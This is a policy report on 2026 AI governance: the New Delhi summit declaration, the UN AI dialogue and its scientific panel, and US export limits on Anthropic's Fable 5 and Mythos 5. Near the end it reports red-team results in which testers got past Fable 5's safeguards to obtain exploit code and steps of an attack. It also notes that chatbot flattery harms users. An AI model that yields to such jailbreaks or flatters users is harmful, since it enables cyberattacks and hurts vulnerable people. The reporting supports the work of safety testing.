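| Safety | AI should be "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust"; no use of "safe" or "safety" and no mention of earlier summits |
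| Governance | "coordination in international governance" as a priority; commitment to start a UN dialogue | No use of the word |
| Sovereignty | Countries should have "ownership of their transition strategies" | Joint work "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Voluntariness | "voluntary" once, about the companies' promises | "voluntary" ten times |

Human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the United Nations are also in the Paris statement and missing from the New Delhi one. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the Paris title, are missing too. Energy use is in both texts, but in New Delhi the governments added a reason to care about it, which was that cheaper systems would widen access.

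India had settled this wording well before leaders arrived. On 10 February EU officials sent member governments a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It matches the final text in substance and has a blank for the number of countries. The delay at the end of the summit was therefore about signatures. If India softened the text to please Washington, it did so before 10 February.

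### Why the United States signed

The day before India published the declaration, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office and led the American delegation, gave a speech that made an American signature look unlikely. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. After the speech, Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration.

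Comparing Kratsios's speech with the two texts helps explain the US signature. He objected to global governance, to the UN's process, and to climate, equity and safety as organising ideas. The Paris statement contained all of these in some form, while the New Delhi declaration contains hardly any. He also told governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic". That fairly describes much of the declaration, but a symbolic text with no demands would not hinder him.

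The declaration also served American commercial interests, because it encouraged every country to adopt more AI. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms lived abroad, and he called slow adoption the main obstacle to AI's benefits. He announced new financing to help developing countries import American chips and models, a scheme to include foreign companies' products in American export packages, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help with installation. The delegation included a senior Commerce Department official, according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

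Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who attended the summit, suggests that the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It cites Kratsios's remark that regulatory frameworks were necessary to earn public trust. But he was talking about laws for Congress to pass, and a government can want rules at home while rejecting them abroad. The signature itself is better evidence of openness, because an administration that had left several international bodies could easily have declined to sign.

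### Why Britain signed

Britain's reasons for signing are harder to establish. In Paris it had complained that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The New Delhi text omits global governance and covers the security of AI systems but not national security. By its Paris standard, Britain had at least as much reason to refuse.

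Britain's priorities were different this time. Before the talks, the UK government (2026) announced that its delegation would "champion how AI can supercharge growth", create jobs and improve public services. The declaration suited those aims. The United States also signed, so Britain could endorse the text without breaking with Washington, and refusing would have left it alone among the G7. These are inferences from the circumstances, but they explain the change better than the wording on security does.

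### What India wanted, and what China did not do

India was the first host from the Global South, and it used the summit to present itself as a place to build and sell AI. Brookings' researchers described the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and reported that India opened it to 300,000 people. The government announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure. India also wanted to change the focus of the summit series. Before the summit, the Asia Society observed that many Asian governments were now more concerned with practical questions, such as how small firms could get compute without depending more on foreign suppliers.

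To attract so many signatories, India gave up language that its prime minister had favored. Narendra Modi had called for "governance and standards" for AI in Paris a year earlier, The Wire reported, but neither word appears in the declaration his government drafted.

China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, who presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. IAPS found the Chinese delegation smaller and quieter than in Paris, and noted that Chen did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had announced the previous summer. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, called China "all but absent". The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, which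 may partly explain China's low profile. China and India are also strategic rivals, so China had little reason to add to India's prestige. It could still endorse the declaration, which mentions open-source AI and national sovereignty favourably, because Chinese officials had long argued for both.

The governments meant different things by sovereignty, though. IAPS distinguished three uses of the word in New Delhi. India meant building its own AI capability, while France meant independence from a few powerful technology companies. Kratsios argued that full self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, by which he meant mostly American technology running under local control. A French minister who buys European models to avoid relying on American ones exercises sovereignty in the French sense but, in Kratsios's view, risks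 falling behind. France and the United States could both endorse the phrase "respecting national sovereignty" because neither had to say which meaning it intended.

### A broad base or an empty one

India's government regarded the result as a diplomatic success. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), a report by the state broadcaster, repeated the official description of the endorsements as "a broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. That view has some merit. The United States and China had not endorsed the same summit text since Bletchley, and the declaration kept both in the summit series while Washington was leaving other international bodies. Governments that have agreed to exchange tools and training material also have a reason to keep their officials in contact, which could later help them agree on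 firmer commitments.

IAPS criticised the declaration for omitting frontier AI entirely, although the heads of the leading companies had spent the week describing how soon it would arrive. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said there that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

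The critics have the stronger argument. Most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text had already accepted stronger language on safety, human rights and the UN when they signed in Paris or Bletchley. The new declaration gained American and British signatures but dropped that language. It does not show substantive consensus, because it contains no obligations and its signatories disagreed about the meaning of at least one of its main terms.

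It is less certain that India removed the missing passages to win over the Americans. The draft of 10 February had already been revised, so it cannot show what India had taken out or for whom. India and many of the countries it had invited had their own reasons to prefer a text about development. The governments that cared about the lost passages could also pursue those issues in the UN dialogue they had backed in Paris, which was due to open in July.

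### The case for middle powers

Some of the missing subjects came up at a side event on 20 February, the day of Kratsios's speech. AI Safety Connect, which brings together officials and experts alongside the summits, asked a panel what policymakers could do about frontier risk. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, argued that the most critical piece of safety infrastructure to build was "coordinated transparency and incident reporting". Under a G7 code of conduct, 25 organisations in nine countries had already reported on how they managed AI risks. Next, Cormann wanted governments and companies to share information about failures and near misses through a common framework. Over time, this could become an international incident response centre that would pass alerts between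 governments and AI developers. Companies that reported in good faith would not face commercial or legal penalties.

That protection is the most debatable part of the plan. Companies will hide near misses if a report can lead to a fine, so some immunity is probably necessary. But a rule that also covered serious harm would let a careless company escape liability by reporting early. Cormann did not explain which incidents the protection would cover.

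He also said that governments and companies should occasionally slow down or pause to test and audit systems before going further. This was a notable contrast with the American position, coming from the head of the OECD.

The panel's moderator, Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, argued that middle powers could influence AI safety by pooling their resources, using their markets as leverage and trying out new kinds of regulation. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, was more modest. She accepted that small states do not make the technology they depend on and often cannot set the rules for it, but denied that this left them powerless. Her example was the Airbus A380, a jet so large that the next aircraft has to wait longer before taking off behind it. To decide how long, officials needed research, simulations and tests in different weather, and airlines needed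 countries' rules to be compatible.

Singapore does not build the A380, but it can decide how the aircraft uses its runways, and an airline that wants to land there has to comply. A government has similar power over an AI company that wants to sell to its hospitals or banks. The difference between aircraft and AI also shows the limits of this power. An aircraft can only harm people near where it flies, while an AI system trained and run in California could harm Singapore without ever being on sale there.

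Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a smaller extent, in China, so he saw no "forcing function" to make the two countries coordinate with anyone else. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, told the panel he thought the main danger was the race between a few laboratories, and that even their investors now had little influence over them.

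Middle powers therefore seem better placed to spread good practice than to slow the race. They can agree on tests, run them on the products that companies sell in their markets, and exchange reports of failures. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, added that even this requires domestic agencies able to enforce standards. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted poorer countries to join large technology companies in practising defence against simulated attacks before they deployed AI widely. On that approach, building capacity also improves safety, so a country does not have to choose between them. The declaration includes none of these proposals for incident reports, enforcement agencies or joint exercises.

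### Whether public opinion explains the divide

Cormann and Kratsios disagreed about slowing down, but both argued that people will not adopt AI systems they do not trust. That makes public trust a practical matter for governments, and perhaps governments disagree because their citizens do.

Two large surveys came out in September 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). Pew's report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), described a mix of excitement and concern, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Five days later, Gallup published a survey that also covered 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed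 concern overall but that worry was high in Western countries. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect AI to improve medicine and still expect it to destroy jobs.

An earlier survey from 2025, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, measured trust in AI systems more directly. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reported that three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that people in emerging economies were more positive about AI even after controlling for age and education, so the difference was not just because respondents there were younger or better educated. The study's leader, Nicole Gillespie, attributed the difference to the greater relative benefits that AI offers in those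 countries.

People also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. Pew found that people in several countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate it responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys, found that Southeast Asians had the most confidence in their own governments as regulators, while people in North America and Europe were more sceptical.

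The gap of twenty percentage points is large and fits part of the diplomatic pattern. Governments in India and much of Africa and Asia put access first, and many of their citizens are keen to use AI. In Europe, more people are worried about AI, and governments have passed stricter laws.

But public opinion is a poor guide to the positions of the most influential governments. North Americans are among the sceptics, yet the American government has been the most openly dismissive of safety. Its position also reversed in the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits because of an election, without a comparable change in public opinion of AI. In the Melbourne survey, China was one of the most trusting countries, and its government argues for more global governance. Singapore was unusually trusting for a rich country, and its government has done more than most to support AI safety research.

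A country's position in the AI industry explains more. The United States wants customers for its companies and resists rules that might slow them down. Countries that import AI want an affordable supply and some protection against losing it, and they would want both even if their citizens were as nervous about AI as Europeans are.

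## The UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel, 2025 to 2026: capacity first or safety first

Most members of the United Nations import AI and do not build frontier models, so voting gives importers more influence there than they have at the summits. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 experts on AI. When the organisers of the first Dialogue asked for priorities, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first.

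### What resolution 79/325 created

An expert advisory body recommended a UN dialogue on AI policy in 2024. That September, governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, and then negotiated the details. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote as resolution 79/325. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both the dialogue and the scientific panel to civil uses of AI.

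| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
| Output | One summary report a year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects | A summary written by two co-chairs |
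| Main limit | Reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Governments do not negotiate a text |

The Assembly tried to stop any one country or employer from dominating the panel. After an open call, the UN Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

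The Dialogue lasts no more than two days a year and takes place alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda has seven themes, including safe and trustworthy AI, capacity-building, human rights and open-source models. The United Nations says it deliberately left out negotiation so that every country could take part on an equal footing. As a result, governments take on no obligations at the Dialogue.

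The Assembly also did not give either body a budget. UN staff support them "within existing resources and mandates", and states, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily if their contributions are made public.

The resolution requires one step beyond discussion. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The results will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins that September. Governments can also decide then whether the two bodies should continue.

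### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, when no delegation asked for a vote, but that consensus meant little. Four weeks later, on 24 September, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He made a similar speech in New Delhi five months later.

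China and Spain took the opposite position that week. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, supported a central role for the UN and criticised unilateralism and protectionism. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the UN the legitimate forum for building agreement on AI. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the resolution.

Neither body the Assembly created can inspect a company, license a model or give a government an order, so "centralized control" describes them poorly. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might become. Governments could cite the "common understandings" of 2027 in later texts that place greater demands on them, and a regulator in Brazil or Kenya could use a UN scientific finding to justify restricting an American product.

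In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

The vote left the United States almost alone, but support for the panel was limited. Of the 193 members, 117 voted in favour, about three-fifths, and 72 did not vote. Some of the 72 may have been absent, which does not necessarily mean they objected.

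### What the consultation measured

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue. They invited governments, organisations and individuals to send written submissions by 30 April 2026, and received 1,532.

Most of the submissions came from outside government. Even if every UN member had sent one, governments would have sent only an eighth of the total. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa.

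ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, helped run the Dialogue and published the main result on the opening day in a press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to place capacity-building first, while most of the other groups "ranked safety first". Transparency, human oversight, and the social, economic and cultural effects of AI also scored highly.

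The form listed the resolution's seven themes and asked each respondent to select up to four as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", according to the joint submission by CCG and GNI (2026), which reproduced the questions. The word "ranked" is misleading because the form did not ask respondents to put the themes in order. A group's first priority was presumably the theme its members selected most often.

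That greatly affects how much disagreement the result implies. Suppose that of 100 governments, 85 ticked capacity-building and 80 ticked safety, and that of 400 civil society groups, 320 ticked safety and 310 ticked capacity-building. These invented numbers would produce the same headline, even though large majorities of both groups chose each theme. ITU's press release gave no figures for the groups, so readers could not tell whether the gap was narrow or wide.

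The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. It was about active engagement by the respondent's own organisation, so it was partly about that organisation's job. A ministry that trains teachers and builds data centres has reason to choose capacity-building, even if its minister worries more about cyberattacks. A research group that tests models would probably choose safety for a similar reason.

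Respondents who ticked safety may also have meant different things by it. CCG and GNI chose it as one of their four themes, but they wanted the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity". Their priorities were cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, including the treatment of the workers who label data for AI companies. A group worried about loss of control could have ticked the same box, so the number of ticks for safety does not show how far respondents agree on policy.

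CCG and GNI also selected capacity-building, partly for safety reasons. They argued that most developing countries have limited means to assess AI risks independently, check a supplier's claims or write rules based on evidence.

The divide may run partly between governments and their own citizens' organisations, rather than simply between poor countries that want access and rich ones that want safety. If more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and most non-governmental groups put safety first, then many people in those regions probably put safety first too. Confirming this would require a breakdown of the answers by region and type of respondent.

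In the consultation, capacity-building was the most common priority, or close to it, among the governments that replied, and safety had broad support outside government. An open consultation can't measure world opinion, because people decide for themselves whether to answer. ITU described the wish to continue the process as an area of consensus because more than five hundred submissions had asked for it, but that is about a third of a self-selected group.

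### What the scientific panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. Its members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, had about three months to write it.

According to the panel's figures on access, which Tanner and colleagues report, the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for roughly 15%.

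The figures leave out smaller data centres and any large clusters that governments or companies have kept secret. They also do not show who can use computing power, because countries without their own clusters can rent it. Renting leaves those countries dependent on the owner and its government.

In a United Nations transcript, one speaker drew a further conclusion from the same figures: "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." The speaker argued that the countries and companies with the most compute have more say over which risks researchers measure, which languages they test and whose safety certificates others accept. For example, if no laboratory with enough compute tests a model in Amharic, a fault that appears only in Amharic may never enter the scientific record. On this view, unequal access is a safety problem because it distorts the evidence about harm.

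The panel's account of the divide covered skilled people, public services and the ability to govern AI, as well as infrastructure. A country could therefore receive chips and remain on the wrong side of the divide if it had nobody to run them or regulate their use.

The panel warned that safeguards, including reliable ways to control AI agents, were not keeping up with capabilities. It found that agents' capacity to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, capacity would grow about three- to sixfold in the ten months between the first Dialogue and the second. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. This harm is already occurring, and it can affect people in any country where the chatbots are available.

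The panel raised the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised on 23 July saw the two reports as a sign of convergence. Both covered biological risks, disruption to jobs and threats to personal autonomy, and both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. The agreement carries some weight because the UN panel drew its members from every region, but less than agreement between two wholly separate groups would, since Bengio led one report and co-chaired the other.

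### Why the panel made no recommendations

The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. They also had little choice, because the Assembly had asked for "non-prescriptive" reports.

There is a good argument for the restriction. The United States had voted against the panel, and China and the EU regulate AI very differently. If the panel had recommended licences for frontier models, governments that opposed licences would have had a reason to dispute its science too. Those governments would find it harder to dismiss a finding about the speed of AI progress as political if it came without a recommendation.

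But the restriction on giving advice also makes the report easier to ignore. A minister can welcome the finding that safeguards lag behind capabilities and then do nothing, without rejecting any advice. The panel may come closer to giving advice in a planned brief on how well different governance instruments work. For example, a finding that mandatory incident reporting uncovers more failures than voluntary reporting would support a mandatory system, even without a recommendation.

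Aneja and Gupta complained instead that the report and the Dialogue seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed, whether frontier companies or governments that promote AI despite its drawbacks. The mandate does not explain this omission, because a finding that a named company's safeguards had failed would be evidence, which the panel could publish without prescribing a remedy.

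### Whether the panel is independent

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a critique in Tech Policy Press. Its title charged that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". This is a narrower charge than bias, and it leaves the panel to show that nobody with an interest in the conclusions shaped them.

In a press release two days earlier, ITU had stated the official position that the members are independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN itself. Several of the Assembly's rules support this. Members serve as individuals and must declare their interests. Governments can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no power to edit the report.

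Other rules leave room for doubt about the panel's independence. The Secretary-General, who campaigns for global governance of AI, draws up the list of members. UN staff support the panel's work, and the Assembly can decide in its 82nd session whether to keep the panel. The resolution also encourages companies to contribute money. Publishing the contributions would reveal any conflict of interest but would not remove it.

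None of this shows that anyone interfered with the report. A panel that excluded everyone with ties to AI companies would also lose people who know how frontier models work. The practical remedy is to publish each member's interests, who drafted which part, and how the panel handled comments, so that outsiders can judge. Even full disclosure would not resolve the American objection, which is about whether the UN should run such a panel at all.

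### What governments said in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. Tammsaar hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945, but the Dialogue could not adopt a text.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked for the most, including a global system for governing AI and guaranteed access for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), he said any future agreement had to be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially the safety of children. He also wanted data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030, and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a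 subject the Assembly had excluded from the Dialogue.

Guterres's practical proposals addressed both capacity and safety. He announced a pledge on child safety and a network for cooperation on capacity-building. He also pressed for a Global Fund for AI and an initiative to make AI's environmental effects more transparent. The fund would matter most to poorer countries, because the Assembly had provided no new money. It would depend on voluntary donations, since Guterres could not compel any government or company to pay.

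The United States sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. The United States was peripheral to the Dialogue, though Aneja and Gupta describe it first as absent and then as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. Sending an adviser let the American government put its view on record without suggesting that the meeting had authority over it.

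Speaking for the EU, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. His warning was slightly awkward because the EU had agreed in the same period to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. European governments evidently felt some of the competitive pressure he was warning about.

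China put capacity first. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance and promoted China's help for other countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". Governments had already used the word "sovereignty" in several other ways in New Delhi.

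Jia's definition of sovereignty is close to the American one, though neither government would probably admit it. Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best available technology. Both definitions concern a buyer's freedom to choose, which suits countries with products to sell. A government that wants to build its own models needs more than a free choice between American and Chinese ones.

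For developing countries, influence was at stake as well as supply. The speaker in the UN transcript said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, took no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Several participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised thought the Geneva talks were these governments' first real chance to shape the rules, but others found the talks too abstract to have any influence.

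### What the co-chairs recorded

Co-chairs López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary. The UN describes these as the co-chairs' own observations, not a negotiated outcome.

The first was that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The second was that gaps in infrastructure, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential. The third was about human rights, especially the protection of children. In the fourth, the co-chairs said that no government or company can govern AI alone and that the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

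The first two points both concern capacity. None of the four is devoted to safety in general, although it was one of the Dialogue's four main subjects and most non-governmental groups had made it their first priority. In the four points, the co-chairs treated risk as something to weigh against opportunity, mentioned harm mainly in connection with children, and did not mention loss of control or weapons. The result therefore reflects the governments' side of the consultation more clearly than that of the non-governmental groups.

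Child safety is an exception, one of the few areas where the American, European and UN positions clearly overlap. The leaders of the G7, including the United States, had also made commitments on it in June. Few governments want to defend chatbots that harm children, and a rule for children's services need not slow the development of frontier models.

The fourth point is weaker than it first appears. In the version published by the UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls for cooperation "to identify areas of possible convergence", which means that participants agreed on the need to look for common ground. A "convening platform" brings governments together but has no authority over them. Even the United States could accept that role for the UN, since its objection was to control.

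Outsiders could easily mistake the summary for a decision. Xinhua reported that the Dialogue had "called for" an inclusive global governance system, when only individual speakers and the co-chairs had done so. The organisers also advertised more than 350 commitments and initiatives on an online hub. Governments, companies and other groups had put these forward voluntarily, so their number is weak evidence of what the 163 delegations agreed.

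Aneja and Gupta objected to the emphasis on capacity. They thought the agenda was based on an assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and pointed out that the organisers had listed opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights. A poor country might gain more from nurses than from a diagnostic system that its clinics cannot maintain. This is a fair warning about government spending, but the co-chairs' insistence on capacity partly addresses it, because a health ministry with the skills to evaluate the diagnostic system could also reject it.

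Not all capacity-building improves safety, though. Subsidising a data centre might increase risk if nobody supervised what ran there. Aneja and Gupta wanted the Dialogue to give regulators tools they could use immediately, such as model rules on disclosure, standards for public purchasing and systems for reporting incidents. A ministry could write such terms into its next contract without waiting for the United States to change its position on the UN.

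## US limits on foreign access to frontier models, June 2026, and the G7 and Pax Silica meetings

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. A foreign health ministry could not have protected its access with a better contract. The restrictions lasted 18 days. During that time, American officials attended a G7 summit in France and hosted a meeting of Pax Silica, and at both they offered friendly countries closer cooperation on AI.

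| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 15–17 June | G7 summit at Évian |
| 25–26 June | Second Pax Silica summit in Washington |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 |
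| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the restrictions, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a voluntary approach to the same danger. The order is mainly about AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

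The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires federal agencies to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. A partner such as a power company might use the model to find and fix its own security weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

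The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, not the public one, and the order sets no length for the period between the two. Trump also barred agencies from treating the section on frontier models as authority to require a licence, clearance or permit before a developer releases a model.

The order is less clear about what the government should do with a model during the 30 days. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that its only stated reason for evaluating a model is to decide whether it is "covered". Officials have no instructions to check whether a model's safeguards work, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether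 it could escape its operators' control, and no evaluation result would delay a release.

The government already had a body for such tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI had agreed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. But Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the new system and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new system would connect to CAISI's work or run alongside it.

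The order also does not specify whether foreign governments or companies can be trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system, so it did not have to be in place when Anthropic released its models a week after the order.

### How the restrictions worked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards to date. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

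On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the company would need a licence to supply either model anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, with financial and civil penalties for violations. The letter arrived at 5:21pm and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter's restrictions covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that night it cut off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

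The Commerce Department imposed the limits through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes several weaknesses in the department's legal position. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. He also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

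The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a computer in the United States and receives an answer, the model never leaves the country. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But the rules covering foreigners inside the United States already exempt some finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. On 23 June, a week before the restrictions ended, one company sued over them.

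Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he attached a list of approved organisations and let their foreign employees use the model too. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations, and on 30 June it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Lutnick withdrew all the controls that day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's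 assessment of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for official tests. These promises are close to the voluntary steps for developers in the executive order.

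### The security case

An administration official told Axios that another company had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The government asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not, and Lutnick then sent his letter. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

This reasoning deserves serious consideration. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, which Anthropic had made available to the public, had the same abilities behind its safeguards. If those safeguards failed badly, a criminal with an ordinary account could use abilities that Anthropic thought only vetted defenders should have.

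Two groups had also got past some of the safeguards. Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had extracted malicious answers within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It was unclear whether the British result influenced the decision in Washington.

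The evidence for acting on the Amazon report is weaker. Anthropic repeated the task with other models and found that all of them, including older and smaller ones, could write the same demonstration. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that had imposed the restrictions, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

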